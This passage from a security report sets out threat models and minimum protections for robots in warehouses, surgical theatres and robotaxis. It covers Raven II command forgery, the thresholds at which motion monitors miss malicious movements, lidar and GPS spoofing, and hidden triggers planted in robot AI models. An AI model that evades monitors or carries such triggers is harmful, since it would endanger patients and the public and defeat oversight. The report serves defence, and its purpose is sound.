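| Compromised supplier | Updates, remote maintenance or a cloud service | Sends the same harmful change to many sites | Loss of the whole fleet |
| Extortionist | A stolen or purchased login | Locks the WMS and fleet manager and demands payment | A closed site and late deliveries |
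| Insider | A valid account and knowledge of the site | Redirects goods or turns off a protection | Theft, or a collision |

Extortion deserves the most attention because attackers can profit directly from a delay. In November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, an American company that hosts warehouse software for retailers, and the British supermarket Morrisons had to use a backup process for its fresh food. The attack didn't touch the robots or the warehouses. It combined extortion with a compromised supplier, so Morrisons couldn't have prevented it with better passwords on its own Wi-Fi.

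Insiders are hard to stop with permissions because they need those permissions to do their jobs. Giving each worker a separate account helps, because logged actions can then be traced to one person. Requiring a second person to approve changes to speed limits, zones or safety settings also helps, and it protects against contractors' honest mistakes as well.

An attacker usually has to defeat both the fleet manager and the safety controller to physically injure someone, so the threat model should record a separate protection for each.

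### Stopping one robot or the whole site

At a site with 40 robots that each make 15 deliveries an hour, stopping one robot prevents 15 of the 600 hourly deliveries, or 2.5%, and perhaps a few more if it blocks an aisle. Stopping the fleet manager prevents all 600. An extortionist will therefore aim for the fleet manager, the broker or the WMS, so the operator should spend more on protecting these than on protecting individual robots.

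The response should depend on how many robots an attacker could control. If one robot in a fleet of 40 starts reporting impossible positions, staff can stop it, cancel its credential and keep the other 39 working. If someone has taken over the fleet manager, every order it sends is suspect and the site has to stop. Sites should decide in advance who may order a full stop, because a supervisor who fears the cost will hesitate, and stopping at every alarm gives attackers an easy way to close the site.

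Even in a warehouse, standing still isn't always safe. A robot shouldn't stop halfway into a lift, and one carrying a raised load may need to lower it. Because a disconnected robot drives on to its last released node, the planner who draws the routes should let the fleet manager release a route only as far as a place where a robot can safely wait. (How far a robot travels after a stop command is a separate matter.)

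The site also needs some way to work without its computers. Check Point (2026) reports that a cyberattack in August 2026 forced some operations at North Carolina Ports onto manual processes, which caused delays. A highly automated warehouse may be unable to switch to manual work, because its aisles may be too narrow for people and it may have no printed record of where anything is. MIT (2025) names the pharmaceutical sector as the leader in redundancy and continuity planning among the companies in its study of automated warehouses.

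### Dividing the site with IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-2, from 2020, explains how to divide a site into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. The operator decides what may pass through each conduit and blocks everything else.

A warehouse could have five zones: scanners and printers, the WMS, the fleet manager with its broker, the robots, and the safety controllers. Scanners would send stock data to the WMS and nothing to the fleet manager. The fleet manager and the robots would exchange only the eight kinds of VDA 5050 message. A supplier's maintenance link would stay closed until someone at the site opened it. An infected scanner could then still corrupt stock records, but it couldn't contact a robot.

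For each zone and conduit, the operator chooses one of four security levels, according to the attacker it has to withstand:

- Level 1: accidental or casual misuse.
- Level 2: a deliberate attack by someone with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3: a sophisticated attack by someone with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems.
- Level 4: a sophisticated attack by someone with extensive resources and strong motivation.

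The standard distinguishes the security level a site wants, the level a product can support and the level the finished installation achieves. A broker may support a separate certificate for every robot, but if the installer gives all 40 robots the same password, the installation doesn't achieve the level the broker supports. Level 2 is probably enough for scanners on an isolated network. The fleet manager should have level 3, because criminal groups can afford specialists and one successful attack would close the site.

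Security levels describe the strength of the attacker, not the severity of an injury, so they can't replace a safety assessment. A level reached at one site may also not hold at another, because it depends on the first site's zones and blocked connections. A visiting robot with its own mobile modem adds a conduit to its maker's cloud that may be missing from the host site's plan.

### What the robot standards and EU law require

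ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, is one of two sets of safety standards that apply to most warehouse robots. It covers driverless industrial trucks, including most mobile robots that carry loads. It mainly addresses accidents such as collisions and falling loads, so compliance is little evidence that a robot can resist an attacker. It also doesn't cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, so a robot that met the standard in a warehouse would need a new assessment before working among hospital visitors.

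ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms (part 1) and the workplaces built around them (part 2). The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements, but only where a security failure could affect safety. A robot arm on a mobile base may have to meet both ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive that didn't mention malicious attacks. It applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and distributors, and covers machines they place on the EU market from that date, so a warehouse doesn't have to upgrade the robots it already owns.

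Three of its duties are especially relevant:

- Connecting another device to the machine must not create a dangerous situation, and the manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a dangerous situation, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate.
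- The machine must record changes to its safety-critical software, and be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.

All three concern safety, so they would largely not cover an attack that halts deliveries or copies the floor map without endangering anyone. Such attacks are the most likely ones on a warehouse, and operators therefore can't rely on the regulation to protect them from extortion.

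An operator can take on a manufacturer's duties by changing a machine, even if the change is purely digital. This happens when the manufacturer didn't plan for the change, it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. Moving a robot to another aisle wouldn't qualify, but installing a new AI model in an old robot could if the robot then moved in ways its existing guards couldn't contain.

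### The minimum for a warehouse

A site with mobile robots should have at least the seven protections below. Most of the evidence comes from cases where a protection was missing, because nobody has run a trial comparing protected warehouses with unprotected ones. If a protection passes the test in the last column, the site can count it towards its coverage.

| Protection | Evidence for it | Test at the site |
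|---|---|---|
| A separate credential and permissions for each robot | DJI and Shark vacuums without such limits; VDA leaves the matter to the broker | Use one robot's credential to send another an order, and confirm that the broker refuses |
| A login on every control page, including internal ones | Brightpick's open control page, confirmed by CISA | Open each page from an ordinary office computer without logging in |
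| Separate networks for scanners, office computers and robots | Kaspersky's scanner findings; CISA also advises isolating control systems from business networks | Try to reach the fleet manager from the scanner network |
| A safety controller that the fleet manager can't override | Default passwords on older MiR robots | Order a robot through an occupied space, using a test dummy |
| Supplier access that opens only on request | Blue Yonder shows how far one supplier's failure can spread | Ask the supplier to connect without notice, and confirm that it can't |
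| A list of software versions, checked against suppliers' notices as well as public databases | Four months between Brightpick's fix and CISA's revised record | Pick a robot at random and compare its version with the list |
| Offline backups and a manual way to ship urgent goods | North Carolina Ports and Morrisons both needed a fallback | Ship one hour's urgent orders with the WMS switched off |

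## Operating theatres

Warehouse staff can usually stop a robot they no longer trust and investigate later. A surgical robot may have an instrument inside a patient when trouble starts, so theatre staff also need a safe way to finish or abandon the operation. Their needs depend on how much of the work the robot does itself.

### Who controls the instruments

Most surgical robots make no decisions. A surgeon at a console moves the controls, and the robot copies the movements inside the patient. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, in new or expanded form, from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) worked under the surgeon's continuous control.

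Other systems only advise the surgeon. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes one of these, TESSA, which the FDA authorised in July 2026. TESSA uses cloud AI to build a 3D model from a patient's scans and overlays it on live video of the joint. A false overlay causes harm only if the surgeon acts on it.

A few authorised systems perform some surgical steps themselves. The TSolution One mills bone to a plan for the individual patient while the surgeon watches, and lasers reshape the eye in a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at level 3 of 5 for autonomy, while *Surgery 4.0* puts the same kind of milling at level 4, so a level number alone is not very informative. In both cases, the surgeon approves the plan first.

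Soft tissue is harder because it stretches and moves. SRT-H, a research system from Johns Hopkins University, uses one AI model to choose the next step in words and another to turn it into movement. In 2025, it operated on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Each procedure had 17 tasks (Fierce Biotech, *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*). It completed all eight procedures without human help, but the tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing as it would in a living patient.

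By September 2026, a learned model had operated on live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained it on 849 recordings of surgeons using hand-held instruments in four rabbits. It then removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits. The model made the cut itself by electrosurgery, which uses a high-frequency current to cut tissue with heat. A surgeon told the model which stage of the operation it had reached and could take control at any time. All four rabbits survived the next week, but four operations on one day can't reveal uncommon failures.

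General-purpose robots are also being tested in surgery. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs, in which a surgeon controlled a humanoid robot from a console. The robot's base drifted slightly during surgery, which wouldn't happen with a robot bolted to the table.

SRT-H, the rabbit system and the humanoids are research projects, and none is approved for use on patients. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. The newest include Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a surgeon-controlled robot authorised in July 2026 for operations such as appendix removal.

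### What the robot connects to

| Part | Job | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's console | Turns hand movements into commands | Move the instruments |
| Robot's control computer | Drives the motors and reports joint positions | Move the instruments despite correct commands, or hide a movement |
| Cameras and scanners | Supply the live view and the surgical plan | Mislead the surgeon or the AI model |
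| Hospital records | Identify the patient and store scans | Supply the wrong plan, or copy private data |
| Shared hospital network | Links these systems | Delay or block messages |
| Supplier's maintenance link | Carries updates and fault data | Change robots in many hospitals |
| Outside link for remote surgery | Carries commands one way and video the other | Delay, cut or alter either |

Surgical robots are gaining more network connections. Surgical Robotics Technology reports that Moon Surgical's Maestro, a robot that assists at the operating table, now has clearance for active Wi-Fi and 5G links to the company's cloud service. A hospital whose threat model describes the robot as isolated would need to revise that model.

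The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* recommend avoiding direct internal connections between the remote-surgery equipment and the medical information system. An infected records computer then can't reach the robot directly. The team still needs the patient's scans, so someone has to transfer them by a controlled route.

### The Raven II experiments

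Much of the early evidence comes from Raven II, a two-armed research robot. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, connected an attacking computer to the network between the robot's console and arms. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard test for surgeons.

An attacker could seriously disrupt the task just by adding delay. In the published times for three participants, the task took an average of 46 seconds without added delay and 310 seconds across six patterns of delay of up to 700 milliseconds. That is nearly seven times as long, although the paper's text reports a fivefold increase. Participants coped better with altered commands. They adjusted within about 1.5 seconds even when the attacker completely inverted the two arms, but random mixtures of changes made them drop blocks or trigger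 the emergency stop.

Raven's worst flaw was that it accepted commands from any sender. An attacker could make the robot ignore the surgeon's commands with one forged message and trigger its emergency stop with another. Sending the second message repeatedly prevented the robot from restarting.

Bonaci and colleagues found that encrypting the data used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processor time. They doubted that a robot could encrypt all its video fast enough, and recommended at least authenticating every message. Authentication would have stopped the forged commands, but it can't stop someone from delaying genuine ones.

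In 2016, Alemzadeh and others attacked from inside the robot's control system, where encrypting the link wouldn't help. They also built a defence that predicts the robot's motion. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, describe how it works. Before a command reaches the motors, software uses a model of the motors and joints to calculate the next position. It raises an alarm if

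|predicted next position − current position| > limit

The 2016 team reported an average accuracy of about 90% in detecting and mitigating malicious commands before they had a physical effect. But the method relies on the robot's own joint-position readings, so an attacker who falsifies them can mislead it.

### How small a malicious movement a monitor can detect

Zhang and colleagues added simulated attacks to recordings from a real Raven II and used them to test newer checks. One check compares the commanded position with the reported one, and another compares motor force with reported movement. The researchers took 1 mm as the largest clinically acceptable error at the instrument's tip.

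| What the attacker alters | Check that detects it best | Smallest detectable error at the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded position | Commanded against reported position | 2.85 mm |
| Motor force | Commanded against reported position | 0.53 mm |
| Reported position | Motor force against movement | 0.81 mm |

An attacker who alters the commanded position could therefore cause an error of almost three times the 1 mm tolerance before this check became reliable. The robot follows the false command accurately, so its actual position soon matches the commanded one again.

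A change counts as "detectable" here if the check, given one altered and one clean stretch of data, ranks the altered one as more suspicious 90% of the time, which is a lenient standard. By that standard, a learned detector could find a sudden falsification of only 0.14 mm in the reported position, but a gradual one had to reach 1.30 mm. In an operation, a detector also needs a threshold for sounding the alarm. This one makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 16 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues found no workable threshold for sudden, gradual or random changes at any alarm rate their data could estimate, so a hospital shouldn't expect the detector to catch a 0.14 mm change reliably.

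Motion checks also can't judge whether a movement is medically right. A robot that smoothly and accurately cuts the wrong duct would pass.

### Attacks on surgical models and remote links

There seems to be no published attack on a surgical AI model comparable to those on general robot models. This is little reassurance, because surgical developers build on general models. The rabbit system uses DINOv3, a general image model, and *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns hidden triggers designed to persist when a developer fine-tunes a robot model for a new job. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language-action models, includes one that makes the robot open its gripper whenever a trigger appears, which could be fatal if the gripper is holding a bleeding vessel.

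A stranger can't easily put a sign in front of a surgical camera, so poisoned training data and altered video are more plausible attacks. Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiments suggest that the alteration wouldn't have to be sophisticated, because their software performed poorly even without an attacker. They had planned for it to recognise the stage of the operation from video, but with the endoscope used on the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In their simulator, replacing the correct stage with the software's estimate cut the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

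Recent trials of remote surgery are more encouraging about ordinary network protection. *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems* describes a surgeon using the Japanese hinotori robot to operate on artificial organs 30 km away. Security devices detected simulated attacks and let the robot's essential messages through, with no visible distortion. The abstract gives the added delay as up to "2 min", presumably a misprint for milliseconds. The result shows that a hospital can inspect the traffic without making the robot unusable, but not how the devices would handle an unfamiliar attack.

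*Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* notes that 5G encrypts traffic and checks identities but is still open to jamming and false base stations. The obvious protection against jamming is a second link by a different route, preferably cable.

### Why the threat model differs

An attacker can hurt patients without tampering with the robot. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. Even short delays matter during an operation. In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a dedicated fibre link with a round-trip delay of about 155 milliseconds, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. An attacker who added a few hundred milliseconds to such a link would bring the delay into the range that badly slowed the students.

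An abrupt stop can leave an instrument pulling on tissue, so a safe shutdown usually happens in stages. The cutting energy is turned off, the instruments are held still, and a surgeon then releases and withdraws them. Shutting off all power at once may not achieve this. When power fails, Raven's brakes hold three joints of each arm in place, which keeps the arm from falling but could also obstruct a surgeon who needs it out of the way.

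Emergency access requires weaker security in a few carefully chosen places. Anyone at the operating table should be able to turn off the energy and withdraw an instrument using physical controls, with no password. For functions that need a login, hospitals often use "break-glass" access, which lets staff override normal permissions in an emergency, records who did so and alerts a supervisor. On a robot, this access should expire after the operation and shouldn't allow anyone to install software. Locking an account after several wrong passwords, which is sensible in an office, could shut out a surgical team mid-operation.

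Patient data are also at risk. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* lists health information, patient videos and records of the surgeon's performance among the data robots can store. A maintenance engineer needs the motor logs but probably not the video, so the robot should store the two separately.

### When the video fails

Suppose a surgeon 30 km away is removing a gallbladder, with a second surgeon at the bedside. The remote surgeon's video freezes while a grasper is holding tissue near the bile duct. A well-designed system would handle the failure like this:

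1. The robot stops receiving confirmation that fresh video has reached the console. It turns off the cutting energy and holds still, keeping the grasper closed.
2. The bedside team uses a screen wired directly to the camera, which doesn't depend on the outside link.
3. The bedside surgeon takes control with a physical switch. From then on, the robot rejects remote commands, including late ones that arrive when the link recovers.
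4. The bedside surgeon checks what each instrument is holding, then continues at a local console or withdraws the instruments and operates by hand.
5. The remote surgeon regains control only after a new identity check, and after both surgeons have confirmed that they see the same picture.

The bedside team has to know that it is allowed to act. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* recommends deciding in advance who can order a takeover, the robot's removal or a switch to another kind of surgery. A team that has to phone for permission could lose the time the design saved.

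Altered video is more dangerous than frozen video because the remote surgeon has no reason to stop and keeps sending genuine commands based on a false picture. Bonaci and colleagues described this attack but did not test it. The camera's computer can sign and number every frame so that the console rejects changed or repeated ones. If the attacker controls that computer, however, altered frames will carry valid signatures. The best remaining protection is someone at the bedside who has a separate camera feed and can notice that the two pictures differ. If they do, the team should treat the video as lost.

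If an AI model controls the instruments, false video could directly cause a wrong movement. The rabbit system had limits that didn't depend on the model's judgement of the scene. It would abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, and the largest error under the model's control was 0.84 mm. It allowed cutting energy only when five conditions were met, including a closed jaw and an operator's interlock. These limits are useful, but an instrument can cut the wrong tissue without breaking any of them.

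Handover can go wrong. In the fourth rabbit, staff gave the model control while one arm was in an awkward posture, and the joint-limit software stopped the model before it could act. People completed the operation by hand. Surgery with no capable surgeon at the patient's side is much riskier because there may be nobody to take over. The Japanese guidelines consider such surgery currently difficult to introduce, for legal and technical reasons.

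### What the rules require

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act binds manufacturers that apply to market a "cyber device". That term covers nearly every modern surgical robot, because the FDA counts even a USB port as an ability to connect to the internet. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and handling security flaws, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the software components. It must provide fixes as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risk, and on a regular cycle for other unacceptable flaws. These duties arise when a manufacturer submits a new or changed device, so an older robot may never have been subject to them.

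FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how the agency expects manufacturers to meet cybersecurity requirements, though its recommendations aren't binding. It recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages. A robot that is secure only behind the hospital's firewall would not meet this recommendation.

The guidance calls for two linked assessments. The safety assessment covers harm, and the security assessment covers how easily someone could exploit a flaw. It uses ease of exploitation because past incidents are a poor guide to how often deliberate attacks will happen. For example, two flaws may be equally easy for anyone on the hospital network to exploit, but one reveals a maintenance log and the other reverses an instrument's movement. The second needs urgent repair because of the harm it could cause.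 Once a tester has exploited a flaw, the manufacturer should expect it to become easier to exploit over the device's life.

IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard from 2021, covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains health software. It calls for security requirements, threat modeling, testing, and processes for handling flaws and updates. The FDA names it as one possible framework. Compliance is evidence of a sound process, but it doesn't show that a particular robot can withstand an attack.

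Under the EU's binding Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must also state the minimum network and security measures a hospital needs, including protection against unauthorised access. A hospital that uses a robot without these measures is operating it outside the conditions its manufacturer assessed.

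Every change to an AI model could require a new regulatory application. In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their possible effects and how the manufacturer will test them. According to an FDA clearance letter, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new premarket notification. Moon Surgical has such a plan for ScoPilot, Maestro's AI function. In the EU, an independent "notified body" generally has to assess substantial changes. The EU's AI Act also lets providers define some changes to learning systems in advance, but the medical-device rules still apply.

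Retraining an AI model can add a hidden trigger or make the model misread images it once handled correctly, even if its connections stay the same. It is therefore doubtful that FDA guidance holds for AI models when it gives "a change to an algorithm", with no change to the software's structure or connections, as an example of a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity. A change plan for a surgical model should include attack tests as well as accuracy tests.

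More specific rules may follow. The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 and scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remote systems (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). AI and surgical robots are also among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### The minimum for an operating theatre

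The evidence for these protections comes mainly from research robots, animals and expert guidelines. The tests should be done on a training model, never on a patient.

| Protection | Evidence for it | Test at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of every command and video frame, with rejection of old ones | One forged message took over Raven II; the hinotori trial found no visible cost from security devices | Replay recorded commands and video, and confirm that the robot and console reject them |
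| Takeover and withdrawal without a password or network | Raven's emergency stop was open to abuse; people had to finish the fourth rabbit's operation | Cut the link during a rehearsal and time the takeover |
| A bedside screen wired directly to the camera | No direct trial; it follows from the danger of false video | Send old video to the console and see whether the team notices |
| Limits on movement and cutting energy outside the AI model | The rabbit system stayed within its limits, though nobody attacked it | Send commands beyond each limit and confirm that the robot refuses them |
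| Separation from records, office computers and supplier links | Japanese guidelines; the FDA's assumption of a hostile network | Try to reach the robot from each of those networks |
| Emergency logins that expire and leave a record | Mostly hospital practice, with little evidence from robots | Use one in a rehearsal, then check the record and confirm that it has expired |
| Attack tests before each model update | Hidden triggers and altered images in general robot models | Ask for the results for the exact version installed |

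A hospital that can't do all of this at once should start with the takeover rehearsal. It needs no new equipment, and the skill protects the patient whether a failure is caused by an attacker, a software fault or a broken cable.

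## Public roads

A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, often has nobody on board except a passenger, whereas an operating theatre has a surgeon nearby who can take over by hand. The company that runs the robotaxi also controls little of what it needs to cross a city, so the robotaxi's threat model has to cover equipment that belongs to cities, phone companies and governments.

### What a robotaxi meets on one trip

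A robotaxi might leave its depot, pick up a passenger, encounter roadworks blocking its route, request help from a remote worker and later drive to a charger.

| What the taxi meets | Does the operator control it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Yes | Someone tampers with parked vehicles |
| Stored map | Partly, if a supplier makes it | A wrong lane or a missing road closure |
| Satellite positioning | No | A nearby transmitter supplies a false position |
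| Traffic lights and signs | No | A power cut, or a sign with hostile instructions |
| Mobile network | No | The taxi loses contact with the fleet manager and remote staff |
| Remote assistance | Yes, sometimes through a contractor | A wrong answer, or none |
| Other vehicles and pedestrians | No | They block the road or move unpredictably |
| Charger | Sometimes | The taxi can't charge, or an attack comes through the charger's data link |

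The operator can't repair anything marked "No", so the taxi has to detect the problem itself and still reach a safe state, usually by parking out of traffic.

### False lidar returns

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. If an attacker's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds before the real echo, the object appears 10 metres too close. Such attacks are hard to recognise, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), because the attacker doesn't touch the sensor or interfere with its digital data. In that study, researchers made Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a nonexistent obstacle in about 75% of attempts, but they tested the vehicle's reaction only in simulation.

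False echoes can also hide a real object, which is more dangerous. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes an attack on newer lidars that fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, so false readings can replace every point in the scanned area. Some attacks don't need a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, which added false objects to its readings or removed real ones. This caused hazardous driving decisions in Autoware, an open-source driving system. They also built a version of the tests for CARLA, a driving simulator, so that others could repeat them safely.

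Researchers at the University of California, Irvine and Keio University presented the best evidence of lidar attacks on a moving vehicle at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Their equipment tracked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and aimed at its lidar from up to 110 metres away. It hid objects from the lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was about 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. They also attacked a vehicle running a complete driving system, though not a robotaxi in commercial service.

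Commercial robotaxis combine lidar with cameras and radar, so hiding an object from the lidar may not be enough to cause a crash. *SoK* (2025) traces the steps from a hidden object to a collision. For the collision to happen, the software must give the lidar more weight than the other sensors, and the attacker must keep the object hidden almost continuously at close range. If either condition fails, the planner may still receive correct information about the car's surroundings. The chance of a crash can therefore be lower than 96% even when an attack succeeds against the lidar 96% of the time.

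One defence is to vary the shape of the laser pulses and reject echoes that don't match. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes this as probably the most appealing option because it is cheap and fast. But the NDSS attack also worked on recent lidars that mark their pulses in a similar way, so this defence is no longer enough by itself.

Vehicles could also detect lidar spoofing by comparing their scans with those of neighbouring vehicles, since an attacker can typically fool only one vehicle at a time. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that does this. The software correctly identified each type of attack in the CARLA driving simulator. On a real road, it would need other equipped vehicles nearby and a way to check that their data are genuine.

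### False satellite positions

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false ones. Most civilian receivers can't tell the difference. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data, which helps receivers that check the signatures. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) covers earlier experiments that fooled commercial receivers and an attack designed to lead a navigation system off its route.

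A robotaxi usually combines satellite positions with motion sensors and compares its lidar scan with a stored map. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that false satellite positions could still mislead such a system. When readings from the other sensors were briefly less certain, Apollo's positioning software gave the false satellite position too much weight, and the error then grew quickly. With the best attack settings, the calculated error was large enough to take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts. When the attacker had to choose the settings in advance, the average success rate was still over 80%. These figures come from six recorded drives to which the researchers added false positions, so they tested the positioning software and not a whole vehicle.

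Relying on lidar alone for positioning would avoid this problem but create another. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a roadside laser that corrupts a vehicle's position estimate by disrupting the match between its lidar scan and the map. The attack assumes that the vehicle has no satellite or motion sensors and that the attacker knows its route. An autonomous bus would be an easier target than a taxi because its route is known, but only if it lacked those other sensors.

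### Vehicle networks and online accounts

In most cars, computers exchange commands over a CAN bus, a shared cable that carries messages to every connected part. A traditional CAN message identifies its type but includes no proof of who sent it, so any computer on the cable can send a fake braking command that looks genuine. Similarly, any machine on an open DDS network can control a ROS 2 robot. Carmakers reduce the danger with gateways that block messages between the entertainment system and the driving controls.

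In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed how much depends on separating a car's entertainment system from its CAN bus. They reached a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over the mobile network, then changed the software on a chip that connected it to the bus. While a journalist drove the Jeep on a motorway at about 110 km/h, they disabled the accelerator. They also disabled the brakes at low speed. They did this to a complete, unmodified car from many kilometres away, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result. The Jeep had a human driver who could still steer it out of traffic.

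Online accounts are often easier to attack than the car itself. In 2024, researchers found that flaws in a Kia website for dealers let them take over a car's remote functions in about 30 seconds, using only its number plate. They could locate, unlock and start the car, but not steer it. Kia fixed the flaws before the researchers published. As in the Unitree and Shark cases, the servers didn't properly check which machines a login was allowed to access. A robotaxi company has to make this check for passengers, mechanics and remote staff, who each need different permissions.

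### What remote staff can command

When a robotaxi's software can't resolve a situation, it can send a request for help to a person in an office. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this practice in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give only information or advice. The table compares its answer with those of three robotaxi companies.

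| Company | What remote staff can do | If contact is poor or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph, which staff had done only in training | The car looks for a safe place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | The car can pull over by itself |
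| Tesla | Change the route or path, unlock doors, restart systems and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | The car checks the connection before accepting commands |

Someone who stole a Tesla worker's login could apparently do the most direct harm. Even at 10 mph (16 km/h), a car can injure a pedestrian or drive into the path of a tram. But according to Tesla's letter, staff must use a physical security device to log in, can connect only to a vehicle that the company's software assigns to them, and can start driving it only when it is stationary. The assignment software is therefore a more valuable target than one worker's account, because it might let an attacker choose the vehicle.

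Where staff can only give advice, the companies say the vehicle will reject anything unsafe. This safeguard works well if the vehicle can check the advice against its own sensors. For example, it can refuse a suggested path with a cyclist in it. The safeguard is much weaker if the vehicle is asking about something its sensors can't determine.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The worker made an honest mistake, but an attacker using a stolen account could give the same answer deliberately.

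*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, uses this case to question the companies' assurances, and the criticism is fair. It also treats Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines as a security risk. Foreign offices fall under different laws, but the worker who made this mistake was in the United States.

The report also compares message delays, which are typically 150 milliseconds each way between a Waymo car and the company's US staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. May Mobility's longest delay is 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. A delay of this length matters little when a car is parked waiting for an answer, but much more when a person is steering it remotely.

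Waymo's letter describes protections much like Tesla's, including physical login devices, encrypted links and separate permissions for each kind of task. These are sensible, but the letters are the companies' own descriptions and include no results from attack tests. All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't judge how often a false answer could cause harm.

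### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

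Waymo (2026) later reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. Requests rose far above their normal level starting at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

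A fleet can cope for hours and then fail quickly once its cars request help faster than staff can answer. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits about five minutes. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block other traffic, including cars that didn't need help. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately could make that difficult.

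The effects look more serious in the city's records than in Waymo's percentages. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven reports involved blocked public transport.

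The two accounts also differ on timing. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first few hours. But at about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Something other than a dark signal may have caused that stop, so both accounts could be accurate. Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped taking passengers but still had cars on the road.

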